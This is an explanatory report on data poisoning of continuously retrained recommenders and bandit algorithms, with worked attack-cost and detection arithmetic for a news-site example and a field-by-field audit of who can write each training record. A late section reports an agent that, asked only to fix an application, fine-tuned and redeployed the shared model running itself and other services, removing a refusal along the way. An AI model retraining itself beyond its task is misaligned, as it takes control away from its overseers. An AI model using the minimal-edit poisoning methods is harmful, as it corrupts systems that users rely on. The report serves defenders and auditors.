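# Data poisoning in deployed machine-learning systems whose operators cannot see who writes the training data

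## How a deployed learner gets its data, and how the data can be poisoned

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes some of a machine-learning system's training records, or adds new ones, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A training record is one row of the data the system learns from. On a news site, for example, a record might show who visited, which article the site showed them, and whether they clicked.

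Many models finish training before anybody uses them, but a *deployed learner* keeps training on the records that its own use produces. For example, the operator of a music recommender or an advertising system may release a retrained version every few minutes, every few hours or every night. The *update cycle* is the interval between two releases, together with the records collected in that time. These records come from strangers' clicks and ratings, and they pass through several separate services before they reach the trainer. The operator did not write them and often cannot tell who did. Anybody who can add records to this stream can influence how the next version of the model behaves.

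### The loop

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016), which introduced Microsoft's Decision Service, describes a loop of four steps: explore, log, learn and deploy. The system chooses something to show, records the choice and its outcome, trains on the records, and releases a new model, which makes the next choices.

The *feedback*, or *reward*, is the outcome of a choice, such as a click, a rating or a purchase. It seldom arrives with the choice. Agarwal and colleagues put the delay at seconds to days, and the feedback often comes through a separate subsystem from the one that made the choice. A program therefore has to match each piece of feedback to the choice that produced it. This step is called the *join*, and a training record is complete only after it.

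The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a current example, the system that picks the next track on Yandex Music's smart speakers. Listeners' plays, skips and likes stream into a processor that groups them into sessions over a window of at least 15 minutes. The processor uses the session identifier to join this feedback to the entry that the serving system wrote when it made the recommendation. Another service rebuilds the listener's history from two other data stores. The finished samples wait in a queue for the trainer, and the serving machines pull a new model every 10 minutes. The delay between a listener's skip and a live model that has trained on it is 45 minutes at the median and 60 minutes at the 99th percentile. Fraud and bot filters screen the data, but whatever passes them goes on to training. *TAGR* (2026) describes a similar loop for live-stream advertising on Kuaishou, a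 Chinese video platform that serves more than 400 million people a day. The trainer continually processes small batches of request logs and feedback, and periodically sends new parameters to the serving machines.

### Bandit algorithms

A news site learns whether a visitor clicked the article it showed, but not whether she would have clicked another, so its choice of article determines what data it gets. Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*, identify this as the main difference from ordinary supervised learning, where predictions don't affect which data come in next. If the site underestimates an article and stops showing it, the mistake can last indefinitely because the site collects no more clicks that could correct it.

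The standard tool for this situation is a *bandit algorithm*, a learner that repeatedly picks one option, receives feedback for that option only, and gradually learns which is best. The options are called *arms*, after the lever on a slot machine. To avoid getting stuck on an inferior arm, the algorithm has to *explore*, or try arms that do not look best. Exploring gives up some reward, and the usual measure of this loss is *regret*, the reward lost by not having picked the best arm every time.

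Our running example is a news site that gets 10,000 visits a day and shows each visitor one of two articles, A or B. A click counts as a reward of 1 and no click as 0. The site's rule for choosing between them stays fixed during the day. At night the site retrains on the day's records, and the article with the higher click rate becomes the next day's favourite. Today the favourite is A. The site showed A 9,000 times and got 900 clicks, a rate of 10%. It showed B 1,000 times and got 60 clicks, a rate of 6%.

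The split of 9,000 to 1,000 comes from the simplest bandit algorithm, *epsilon-greedy*. With a small probability ε the algorithm picks an arm at random, all arms being equally likely; otherwise it picks the arm with the best average so far. With K arms, this gives

> chance of the current favourite = 1 − ε + ε/K
> chance of every other arm = ε/K

The site uses ε = 0.2. With two articles, A's chance of being shown is 1 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9 and B's is 0.1. Always showing A would have brought about 1,000 clicks instead of 960, so the day's regret is 40 clicks, lost because the site kept testing B. Theorists usually let ε shrink over time. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) derives its main result for an ε that falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of the round. The site keeps ε constant, which makes sense when the articles and the readers' tastes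 keep changing.

Epsilon-greedy explores without regard to what it already knows. The *upper-confidence-bound* algorithm, or UCB, explores where it knows least. It gives each arm a score made up of the arm's average reward and a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the arm with the highest score. In the version that Jun and colleagues attack, the score of arm i is

> m(i) + 3σ √(ln t / n(i))

where m(i) is the arm's average reward so far, n(i) the number of times the algorithm has picked it, and σ a bound on how noisy the rewards are. The bonus shrinks as an arm collects records, and grows slowly while the arm goes unpicked. For clicks, σ = 1/2 is a safe value. Fed with the news site's log, UCB would then score A at 0.10 + 0.048 = 0.148 and B at 0.06 + 0.144 = 0.204, and would show B next. B does not look better. It has a ninth as many records, hence three times the bonus, and the algorithm treats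 it as possibly better until more data come in.

Both algorithms rely on plain averages of logged rewards. An average treats all rewards the same regardless of their source, which is most of what makes poisoning possible. Exploration limits the attack, because an epsilon-greedy site will still show each article some of the time, whatever an attacker does to the averages.

### Why the log keeps the chance of each choice

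The day's log holds fifteen clicks on A for every click on B, though readers are less than twice as likely to click A when shown it as they are to click B when shown B. With two articles and a constant chance of showing each, dividing each article's clicks by its showings corrects this imbalance. In a real system, those chances vary by visitor and model version, so a simple division would combine cases that aren't comparable.

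The remedy is to write down the odds at the moment of choosing. Agarwal and colleagues log each interaction as four items: the context x (what the system knew about the visitor), the action a (what it showed), the reward r, and p, the probability with which the system made that choice. From such a log an operator can estimate how well *any* rule for choosing would have done, including rules that nobody has ever run. The *inverse-propensity estimate* of a rule is

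> (1/N) × the sum of r/p over the records in which the rule would have made the same choice

with N the number of all records, matching or not. Dividing by p makes up for rarity. If the site showed an article to only one visitor in ten, each click on it stands in for ten.

In the example, the rule "always show A" matches 9,000 records with 900 clicks, each at p = 0.9. The weighted sum of clicks is 900/0.9 = 1,000, so the estimate is 1,000/10,000 = 0.10. "Always show B" matches the other 1,000 records, which have 60 clicks, each at p = 0.1. The weighted sum is 60/0.1 = 600, so the estimate is 600/10,000 = 0.06. Both estimates match the observed click rates. The same log could also give an estimate for the rule "show B to people on phones and A to everyone else", if x records the device.

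The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it is right on average however lopsided the log is, but removing the bias adds noise. Agarwal and colleagues give an error bound inversely proportional to the square root of N times the smallest p in the log, so a tenth as much exploration requires ten times as many records for the same accuracy. If p can be zero for some choice, no amount of data is enough. Plain UCB has this problem because it chooses without randomness and so has no odds to log.

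A click on B at p = 0.1 therefore has a weight of 10 in this estimate, while a click on A has a weight of about 1.1. The larger weight corrects for B being shown less often, but it also means that anyone who can write to the log can shift the estimate more with a false click on a rarely shown item than with one on a frequently shown item.

The estimate depends on the accuracy of the four logged items, and p can be wrong even without an attacker. Agarwal and colleagues mention that editors at MSN, Microsoft's news portal, sometimes lock a breaking story in place, and that typical systems then log the editors' choice. A p computed for the algorithm's choice would be wrong for that record.

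### Poisoning, as against tricking a finished model

In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or modifies samples in a model's training data. The attacks most people have heard of instead alter an input to a model that has already finished training, as when somebody puts stickers on a stop sign and a vision system reads it as a speed limit. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this *evasion*. The vision system reads the sign correctly once the stickers are removed, but a poisoned model keeps giving bad answers to people who never met the attacker until somebody retrains or replaces it.

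The definitions assume a training stage followed by a deployment stage, but a deployed learner goes through both in every update cycle, which blurs the line between them. A click is both ordinary use of today's model and training data for tomorrow's. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) calls attacks on this running feedback loop *live data poisoning*, to distinguish them from static poisoning, which happens before release. Its example is a travel-booking program that learns from ratings. A network of hijacked computers gives five stars whenever the program picks a certain overpriced scam provider, and one star when it picks an honest one.

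NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. NIST also describes a case in industrial plants that closely resembles the news site's. Plant operators often retrain their attack detectors on data from the running plant because its normal readings drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining can get the detector to accept those signals as normal, so it later misses the real attack.

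### Who could do it

Jun and colleagues raised this concern for bandit algorithms in 2018. They observe that industrial systems choose an arm, collect its reward and update the model in separate places, citing the Decision Service paper as one of two references. An attacker could intervene where the pipeline joins a reward to the chosen arm, or where it sends the joined record to the module that updates the model. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, also motivate the study of data poisoning by pointing to distributed collection and updating, and to a learner unaware that someone else can access its training data.

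This argument rests on architecture, and neither paper reports a real break-in to support it. The architectural part has held up well. In Yandex Music's 2026 pipeline, data passes through a stream processor, several stores and a queue between the listener and the trainer. Having many parts doesn't by itself make a pipeline open to attack, but it does mean that permissions must be set correctly in many places.

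The research on poisoning deployed learners deals with three kinds of attacker, and a defence against one may do nothing about another.

The *stored-data attacker* can read and edit the collected records before the next update. Ma and colleagues give the example of a news site. Someone gets into the back end at night and changes the rewards that the site collected during the day. The site updates its model on the altered records, and the next day it shows what the attacker wanted. Because this attacker can see the whole batch, they can calculate the smallest change that will work before altering anything. Ma and colleagues let the attacker alter only rewards, to keep the mathematics simple, but note that someone with such access could also add or delete records, or change the visitor information in them.

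The *in-transit attacker* operates inside the pipeline while it runs. In Jun and colleagues' model, this attacker sees each choice and its true reward, then passes an altered reward to the learner. The attacker must decide immediately, without knowing what later visitors will do, and can change only the reward for the arm the learner just picked.

The *feedback-only attacker* is an outsider who can only submit feedback and cannot alter anyone else's records. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) proposed a model of this kind in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* because they found the in-transit attacker unrealistic. They argue that nobody can keep overwriting the ratings that thousands of real customers give to restaurants. People can, however, register fake accounts. Their fake ratings must be valid, between one and five stars, and the genuine ratings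 stay in the data. A fake customer may rate any restaurant, regardless of which one the system recommended. Not every application allows this. If a news site accepts a click only when it can match the click to an actual showing, the outsider has to wait until the site offers B, which happens on one visit in ten.

The stored-data attacker and the in-transit attacker both have access to the data, as intruders or as insiders. The feedback-only attacker is the weakest of the three because they lack this access, but far more people could carry out this attack, since any customer can give feedback. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found Amazon sellers recruiting reviewers in private Facebook groups and refunding their purchases in return for five-star reviews.

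The categories can overlap. Deployed bandits often start from a historical log, and the 2026 paper studies an attacker who adds fake records to that log before launch. Like an outsider, this attacker can only add valid records and cannot change or delete the genuine ones. But the attacker can also read the genuine log first, which an outsider normally cannot do.

The literature names attacks inconsistently, so it is better to classify them by what the attacker can read, change and add. An attack on "feedback" may come from an insider or an outsider. In *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback* (2023), the attacker intercepts every real click and may change it before the learner updates. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) uses "feedback poisoning" for what an ordinary chatbot user can do with prompts and votes. "Offline" and "online" are not much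 clearer. For Jun and colleagues and for Liu and Shroff, an offline attacker edits a stored batch and an online attacker works in transit, whereas the "offline" attacker in *Beyond Reward Suppression* only adds new data.

Papers also define *attack cost*, meaning how much the attacker must change or add, differently. Jun and colleagues add up the sizes of all changes to the rewards. Liu and Shroff do the same for attacks on data in transit, but use squared changes for stored data. *Beyond Reward Suppression* counts fake records. These definitions nearly agree for clicks, because turning a 0 into a 1 changes the reward by exactly 1, so the total change, squared or not, is the number of altered clicks. For star ratings or sales revenue, attack costs from different papers cannot be compared without conversion.

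The attacker wants the news site's system to favour B over A. If it does so after the night's update, the site will show B about 9,000 times the next day and A about 1,000 times. At the true click rates, B will get 540 clicks and A will get 100, for a total of 640 instead of 960.

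## Tracing who can write each training record

An auditor can find out who could make the news site favour B by following a single training record from the reader's screen to the trainer and noting who can set or change a value at each step. Microsoft's Decision Service is a good system to practise on because Agarwal and colleagues described its parts and the messages between them in unusual detail, and MSN used it in production from early 2016 for tens of millions of readers. The details are ten years old, but Yandex Music's 2026 pipeline has a similar layout, with a join, a queue, a trainer and a model store.

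### From the reader's screen to the model

Suppose the news site runs on the Decision Service and a reader opens its home page.

1. The site's web server gives the *client library*, the code that makes the choice, a description of the reader (the context x) and an *event key*, an identifier for this one visit. The library picks article B, which had a probability p of 0.1, and sends a message with the key, x, B and p to the *join service*.
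2. The reader clicks. A second message goes to the join service, with only the key and the reward, r = 1.
3. The join service waits for a fixed time after the first message. MSN set this wait to 10 minutes. If a reward with the same key arrives in time, the service combines the two messages. If none arrives, it fills in a default reward, such as 0. It then releases the complete record (x, a, r, p).
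4. The *online learner* trains on the record and saves a new model in the *store*. The store also receives a copy of the record for later experiments.
5. The client library downloads the new model and uses it for the next readers. MSN's servers received a new model every 5 minutes.

Messages travel between these programs through queues, which can replay up to seven days of traffic after a failure. The wait in step 3 gives slow and fast clicks the same chance of being counted. Without it, clicks on a catchy headline would reach the learner first and make the article look better than it is.

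A row that looks like a single observation therefore comes from at least two senders and passes through a program that may add another value. The people with access may also work for different teams or companies. MSN replaced the standard join service with its own, which used a database shared by several sections of the page. Complex, a publisher, let Microsoft host the whole loop, including a join service shared by several customers. In both arrangements, the auditor has to check whether someone who manages one section's or customer's data can also write to another's.

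### Fields with an unknown writer

MSN's servers chose the articles, and the readers' browsers reported the clicks. The browser reported a click by requesting a web address that contained the reward and the event key, neither of which identified the sender.

The key ties the click to one visit, and a person without a valid key has no record to attach a reward to. But the browser needs the key to report the click, so the person whose behaviour the site is trying to measure has it too, as does any script or extension running in that browser. The key shows that somebody received the page, but not that a human read the headline and clicked. A cryptographic signature on the key would stop outsiders from inventing keys, but a browser with a genuine key could still report a false click.

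Most rewards have no sender, because the join service fills in a 0 when no click message arrives. On the news site's example day, 960 of 10,000 visits brought a click, and the service filled in the other 9,040 rewards. It records the same 0 whether the reader found the article dull, the browser blocked reporting, the message was lost, or a saboteur held it back for eleven minutes. Anyone who can delay or drop messages can therefore set a reward to 0 without permission to write data.

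The context is harder to trace because its history goes back further. MSN's records included age, location and the topics of previously clicked stories for logged-in readers, but only location for everyone else. Independent processes, some older than the Decision Service, could update such features, and these processes were not necessarily designed with machine learning in mind. Because the reading history consists of earlier clicks, a false click can count twice, first as a reward and later as part of a reader's context.

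Other customers' contexts had still more writers. The web interface that Complex used lets a site put context features into the address that the browser requests, so the reader's browser can carry x as well as r. For articles and videos, a *feature generator* fetches the public page and sends it to separate cloud services, which might return a score for the sentiment of the text, so whoever writes the page influences that score. Agarwal and colleagues needed several weeks to reproduce a click statistic already in use at TrackRevenue, a company that chooses landing pages for advertisements in apps. The company's way of collecting the statistic had changed over time, and the descriptions they received changed too. Establishing how a field is produced can therefore take an auditor weeks, even when the companies involved cooperate.

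MSN's editors also affected the records, since they selected the candidate articles and sometimes locked a story in place. The Decision Service logs the algorithm's choice as soon as it is made, which keeps the probability p correct. But the log doesn't show whether a later step replaced the article before the reader saw it.

For a news site built like MSN's, the inventory might start like this:

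| Field | Who writes it | How the writer is authenticated | Who can change it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| x: the reader | Profile services, partly from the reader's own past clicks | Services: by access to the profile database. Past clicks: not at all | The profile services, if the record holds only a reference to the database |
| x: the article | Its author and editors; content-analysis services | By access to the publishing system | Anyone who can edit the page or the saved features |
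| a and p | The client library | By access to the site's servers | Anyone who can write to the queues or the join service; editors can change what the reader sees without changing the log |
| r: a click | The reader's browser | Not at all: the key identifies the visit | Anyone who can write to the queues or the join service |
| r: no click | The join service, when the time runs out | No message exists to authenticate | As for a click |
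| The stored copy of the record | The join service | By access to the store | Anyone with write access to the store |
| The model | The online learner | By access to the store | Anyone who can save a newer model there |

"By access" is a weak form of authentication, so the next step is to list the human and automated accounts behind each of those entries. The last row isn't part of a training record, but it matters because the client library uses the most recent model in the store unless the application specifies a version. Someone who can save a model there could therefore replace the one in use without poisoning any training data.

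Only the choice a and its probability p can be checked independently. The client library derives its random numbers from the event key and an application identifier, and records which model it used. Anyone with the same x, key and model can therefore recompute a and p, but not r. If the results don't match the record, something has changed.

### From data errors to attacks

Agarwal and colleagues were concerned with accidental errors, and described distributed data collection as a common source of them. To measure the damage, they introduced faults they had seen in practice into MSN's data. They trained on 80% of a day's records with a fault added, tested on the untouched 20%, and compared the performance predicted in training with the test performance. With correct data, the two were always within 5% of each other.

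Overriding the logged action in 10% of the training records, as an editor might, made the two figures differ by a factor of 3.0. Removing the readers' demographic features gave a factor of 2.4, and replacing the browsing history in 20% of the records with default values gave 1.2. The worst fault, at 8.7, was letting the chosen action leak into the context as a feature, which the model relies on in training but doesn't have when it must choose. These factors measure how misleading the predictions become, not how many clicks a site loses. The faults also affected records regardless of their value, whereas an attacker would pick the records that matter most.

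The remedies in the Decision Service keep a record consistent, so that the learner trains on the same values the system had when it chose. A false click can still produce a consistent record if it arrives with the right key within the ten minutes, because the join service then attaches it to the right visit.

The attack papers started from the same architecture but identified points where an attacker could interfere. Jun and colleagues place their attacker at the join or just after it, and Ma and colleagues place theirs in the pause between two updates; both cite the Decision Service paper. In *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, Liu and Lai (2021) note that choices and rewards cross the network as data packets, which an adversary could intercept and modify. As a possible attacker, they suggest a restaurant that wants a recommender to show it more often.

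Liu and Lai's comparison of the fields is useful for an inventory because write access to some fields gives an attacker more power than write access to others. An attacker who controls r can set it to any value, but one who controls a can only swap the article after the learner chooses it and before the reader sees it. If the learner picks A, the reader sees a different article, and the reader's reaction is recorded for A. To make B look good, the attacker has to show something worse than B in A's place, so Liu and Lai assume that the promoted option is not the worst one available. On a site with only A and B, the attacker has nothing worse to show. They consider x the hardest field to change, because the attacker has to act before the learner chooses.

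MSN's editors make the same swap, with permission, when they lock a story. A site that lets business rules replace the algorithm's choice already has the mechanism, so the remaining question is who can use it. Logging both the algorithm's choice and what the page finally displayed would at least make the replacements visible.

### Why the learner cannot tell

Agarwal and colleagues define the learner as receiving only a stream of (x, a, r, p). The event key is used in the join and isn't passed to the learner.

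The row "reader on a phone, article B, click, p = 0.1" may have come from a reader who liked the headline, B's author clicking in her own browser, a program running a fake account, or an employee who changed a 0 to a 1 in the data store. In each case the learner gets the same four values and averages them in the same way. Collecting more rows of this kind doesn't help identify the source, because the rows contain nothing that distinguishes these cases.

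Programs earlier in the pipeline have more information about where a record came from. A web server has access to the network address a click came from, the account that was logged in, and the time. If the pipeline discards this information at the join, nobody can reliably restore it later. The pipeline therefore has to start recording provenance when the message arrives. Provenance is a trustworthy account of where a record came from and what happened to it.

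Genuine logs also contain odd records, so oddness alone does not show that a record was forged. *DynamiX* (2025), which describes a system for personalised advertising, reports that separate systems logged the showing of an advertisement and the resulting *conversion*, such as a purchase. The record of the showing often arrived up to a minute after the record of the conversion it had led to. Many showings had recorded viewing times of a few milliseconds or several hours. The team removed the outliers before its analysis. An impossible order of events can therefore result from an ordinary logging delay, and a filter that rejected every odd record would discard a good deal of genuine data.

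### What has changed since 2016

Operators have become much better at keeping records consistent. To stop features from changing between the model's choice and training, the system in *Prompt Generation Technical Report* (2026) saves the raw features that the live model used straight into the training table, and over 99% of features then match between serving and training. The join has barely changed. In *Request-Only Optimization for Recommendation Systems* (2025), it closes after 16 minutes on average, compared with 10 minutes at MSN. That paper's system also keeps one copy of the user's features for all the items shown in response to a request, so an altered feature affects all of those items.

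The user history that serves as context in each training record has grown much longer. Yandex Music's model reads up to 8,192 past events per listener, and Meta has tested histories of up to about 64,000. A false play is feedback in one record and then part of the context in many later ones, for as long as it stays in the history. According to the *Sona Technical Report*, the serving system notes the time up to which it read the history instead of saving the history with the record. Two stores later supply the events, one holding the last 72 hours and the other the longer past. Where they overlap and disagree, the system uses the long-term store's version, so someone who can write to that store can override what the live event stream recorded for that period.

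Meta used to copy a user's whole history into every training record. *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (Guo, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that stores the older history once. Each record holds only the most recent events and a pointer to the rest, consisting of a start time, an end time, a length and an optional checksum (a short number computed from the data that changes if the data change). An intruder previously had to alter many copies, but now one alteration reaches every record that points to it. If the operator switches the checksum on, it can reveal an alteration made after the recommendation, but not a false event that was already in the history when the recommendation was made.

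Guo and colleagues also describe these events as never modified or deleted once written, but a daily job rebuilds the entire stored history from source data and removes events that belong to deleted accounts or deleted content. The job removes them for a good reason, since users have a legal right to deletion. But whoever controls the job can rewrite every user's stored history, and an inventory that treats the events as immutable would leave that person out.

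One record now trains many models. At Meta, the models that collect, narrow down and rank candidates for the same product share one dataset, and hundreds of training jobs may read it at the same time. Yandex Music uses a single pass over listeners' events to feed both its live model and the models that might replace it. If those events contain poison, all of these models train on it, so comparing them may show nothing unusual.

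The largest change is in the source of the reward, which in 2016 was a person's behaviour or a default. In *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026), a *reward model* trained on real showings scores advertisements that the main model proposed and that may never have been shown to anyone. The operator uses it because real showings are too few and trying more options on live users costs money. Sona's ranking component similarly learns to reproduce the scores of a larger "teacher" model, which trained on a year of logs and gets fresh data every day. Anyone who wrote the records that a scoring model trained on can influence its scores, so an auditor has to trace those records too. In the advertising system that *TAGR* describes, the main model and the reward model learn from the same stream, so a false click can reach the main model both directly and through the scores.

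### Contractors, bought data and scraped pages

Some of a deployed learner's training data comes from outside its own feedback loop. Sona's track descriptions, for example, start from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni model, which processes the first 90 seconds of the audio along with the title, artists and tags. Whoever supplies the title and tags can therefore influence the description. The people who wrote Qwen's training data can also influence it, though less directly.

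Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints from outside suppliers can make coding agents run an attacker's code. A buyer can check who the seller is and whether the file arrived intact, but neither check shows who wrote the rows. Similarly, a company that pays a labelling contractor to mark reviews as abusive or to pick the better of two answers can authenticate the contractor's account but may not know which person or program gave a particular label.

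Scraped web pages are open to the most writers, since anyone who can publish on a site the scraper visits can contribute. How much influence such a writer has depends on the kind of model. *A small amount of bad data can 'poison' even the largest AI* (Nolan, 2025) reports an Anthropic study in which a few hundred documents were enough to poison even the biggest language models. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* makes the same point about models that write code, that the number of poisoned examples matters rather than their share. In one experiment, about 20 among 450,000 were enough to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The news site's click rates, by contrast, depend on the share of false clicks. Twenty would noticeably raise the rate of an article shown 1,000 times but hardly change that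 of one shown 450,000 times. An operator can therefore disregard a small source when the model only takes averages, but not when fine-tuning a language model (training it further on new examples).

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who openly hope to make chatbots useless by corrupting their training data. AI agents may also write training data. In September 2026, researchers reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received some 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) covers further sites. Nothing suggests that the agents meant to poison anybody's training data, but a scraper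 that included the wiki because people had long written it would have collected mostly machine-written text.

### AI agents with permission to retrain

AI agents can also work inside the pipeline. *DataClawEval* (2026) tests them on data-engineering jobs from industry. In one task, the agent gets a raw log with 27 fields that credits user actions to advertisements. It has to select the valid records and write the number of records and distinct users to a new table. An agent that does this work in production chooses which records to include, which affects every total in the table.

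*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 report by the AI security company Irregular, describes a system that Irregular set up in which a single *open-weights* model, one whose parameters anybody can download and run, had two roles. One copy powered an application that translated plain requests into "kelp", a query language that Irregular had made up. Another copy powered a coding agent that maintained the application. At first the application got none of the held-out test queries right. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect results and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly, but didn't mention training.

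Irregular had given the agent access to the application's code, the model's parameters, the training tools and the means of deployment. The agent concluded that the shared model was the problem. It chose training data, fine-tuned the model, and replaced the version that powered both the application and future copies of the agent.

The setting strongly affected how often agents proposed fine-tuning. They proposed it more often when they had training tools and model parameters at hand, and less often when the application had an obvious fix in its own code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code pointed to training, though they completed the whole update less reliably. The experiments show that this can happen without an attacker or a stolen password. They don't measure how often it happens in companies, because they were controlled and put every necessary tool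 within reach.

Irregular also found that such an update could teach a model confidential details, which the model could repeat even after it lost access to their source. In another demonstration, retraining removed a refusal the model had learned earlier. Both changes affected every service that ran on the shared model, including services the agent had no instructions to touch.

Research is moving towards training records written by the model that trains on them. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents a method by which a language model writes its own fine-tuning data and can choose the training settings.

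An inventory that lists a coding agent only under "application code" can therefore omit most of what the agent can change. Irregular points out that training a model and deploying one may each be legitimate engineering work, but together they can produce a lasting change that nobody separately authorised. It recommends controls on whether the agent's task includes changing the model at all, and on how the operator evaluates and approves the result. For the news site, this means recording separately whether an agent can edit click records, start a training run or release a model, and who must approve each step.

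## Judging the risk in the update schedule

Most operators retrain in batches rather than after every click. Ma and colleagues say that operators usually retrain either several times an hour or once a night, when fewer people visit. MSN retrained every five minutes, while Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has released retrained models about every five hours. The interval affects how many records an attacker must change and how easily the operator can notice the attack. A schedule that forces the attacker to change more records often makes the attack harder to notice.

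### What the interval gives each side

A click that arrives at nine in the morning stays in the news site's store until the nightly update, and anyone with write access can change it until then. By midnight the attacker can also count the clicks on both articles and see that 41 false clicks are enough, because they raise B from 60 clicks to 101 in 1,000 showings, just above A's 10%. An attacker who had to choose the number in the morning would need about 57 false clicks to be 98% sure of success, because B might get unusually few clicks that day or A unusually many.

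The release time is usually predictable, so the edits only have to go unnoticed until then. After that, the attacker can leave. The poisoned model keeps running until the next update, so Ma and colleagues treat that whole period as the target of the attack. For the news site, this means a day of showing mostly B, at a cost of 320 clicks.

The operator gets the same day to inspect the complete batch before the model trains on it, and can go back to yesterday's model if needed. A system that learns continuously has an earlier model to restore only if it saves one. Agarwal and colleagues describe how the Decision Service saves its model and, after a failure, loads the last saved version and replays the queued records from that point. This works well after a crash, but after a poisoning it would train the restored model on the same false clicks again unless someone had removed them from the queue.

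Time to inspect new data is useful only if somebody uses it. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, calls for verification and validation each time new data or user feedback enters a model. A person could do the one check a day that a nightly schedule requires, but MSN's pace requires 288 a day, which a program has to do.

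### The news site on two schedules

Suppose the news site trains only on the latest batch, and its operator is choosing between one update a night and 20 a day (one every 72 minutes).

| | Once a night | 20 times a day |
|---|---|---|
| Records in a batch | 10,000 | 500 |
| Clicks on A | 900 of 9,000 | 45 of 450 |
| Clicks on B | 60 of 1,000 | 3 of 50 |
| Clicks B needs to beat A | 101 | 6 |
| Edits per batch | 41 | 3 |
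| Edits per day | 41 | 60 |
| Clicks lost per poisoned update | 320 | 16 |

The attacker needs 60 edits a day on the fast schedule, not many more than the 41 needed on the slow one. On either schedule, bringing B level with A takes 40 edits a day, two for each of the 20 batches. B then needs one more edit per update to win, which adds 20 edits a day on the fast schedule and one on the slow schedule.

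The edits are much harder to notice in the small batches. B's clicks vary by chance even when nobody interferes, and the usual measure of this variation is the standard deviation, here √(showings × click rate × (1 − click rate)):

> nightly: √(1,000 × 0.06 × 0.94) = 7.5 clicks, and 41 / 7.5 = 5.5 standard deviations
> 20 a day: √(50 × 0.06 × 0.94) = 1.7 clicks, and 3 / 1.7 = 1.8 standard deviations

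With a true click rate of 6%, B would get 101 or more clicks in 1,000 showings less than once in a million days. It would get 6 or more in 50 showings about 8% of the time, so on the fast schedule an alarm set at 6 clicks would go off falsely once or twice a day. The number of edits an attacker needs falls in proportion to the batch size, but chance variation falls only in proportion to its square root. Smaller batches therefore make the attack harder to distinguish from chance.

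The fast schedule does make the attacker work for longer. They have to get into the store 20 times a day, or leave a program there, and if they lose access, A becomes the favourite again at the next honest update. The site then loses 16 clicks to the last poisoned model instead of 320. An attacker who can't read the batch first is also worse off on the fast schedule, since they need 6 false clicks instead of 3 to be 98% sure of succeeding. Frequent updates are therefore a reasonable protection against somebody who gets in once, but they mostly help an insider with permanent access to avoid detection.

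An operator can recover some of the lost visibility by training on small batches but checking the whole day's records together. Once B is the favourite, the site shows it 450 times per batch and A only 50 times, and the attacker can keep B ahead with the fewest changes by deleting 3 of A's 5 clicks. Over a full day, the site would show A 1,400 times and record 83 clicks instead of about 140, which is 5 standard deviations too few. The operator would learn this in the evening, after losing the 320 clicks. They would also have to be confident that readers had not lost interest in A, as happens with news articles.

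The time between updates matters only because it affects how many records each batch holds. At 1,000 requests a second, MSN collects 300,000 records in five minutes, so it can update often and still have large batches. The publisher Complex had about 35,000 events a day, so a five-minute batch there would hold around 120.

### How long a record counts

So far the news site has used only the latest batch for each update. Suppose it still updates nightly but uses a sliding window of seven days. B now has 420 clicks in 7,000 showings and needs 701, so the attacker has to add 281. If they add them all to the last day's records, B's clicks for that day rise from 60 to 341, which is easy to notice.

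The site then shows B 9,000 times the next day, and honest readers click 540 times. With the oldest day gone, B has 1,181 clicks in 15,000 showings, or 7.9%, and A is the favourite again. The attacker has needed almost seven times as much tampering as before to gain the same single day. With a 30-day window, editing only the last day's rewards would not work, because B would reach only 9.1% against A's 9.7% even if every showing of B that day counted as a click and none of A's did. This limit doesn't apply to an intruder who can also edit the older records.

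Honest clicks correct the mistake here because promoting B produces a lot of evidence about B. Honest data doesn't correct every kind of poisoning. A backdoor in a language model, for instance, can survive a lot of honest training data that never contains the trigger.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out the effect of memory for a simple attack detector. The detector averages past traffic and accepts anything within a fixed distance, the radius, of that average. The attacker sends data at the edge of the accepted region. Each item moves the average a little, and the region moves with it, until it includes the real attack. If the detector starts with n items and the attacker sends i more, the average moves by

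> at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, if the detector keeps all history
> i/n radii, if it keeps a fixed number n of items

With n = 1,000, moving the average by five radii takes at least 147,000 items if the system keeps all history, and at least 5,000 if it discards an old item for each new one. When all history is kept, each new item counts for less than the one before, so the number of items needed grows exponentially with the distance. Kloft and Laskov tried several rules for choosing which old item to discard, including discarding the one most similar to the new item, but none restored this protection.

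Both formulas assume that the attacker sends all the new data. If they send only a share ν, the expected movement with a fixed window never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long they continue. For a 10% share, the limit is 0.11 radii. This bound assumes that the detector keeps accepting all honest traffic. A detector that has drifted may reject some of it, and the paper analyses that case separately. Still, capping the attacker's share of the data limits how far they can move the detector, whereas a larger window only slows them down.

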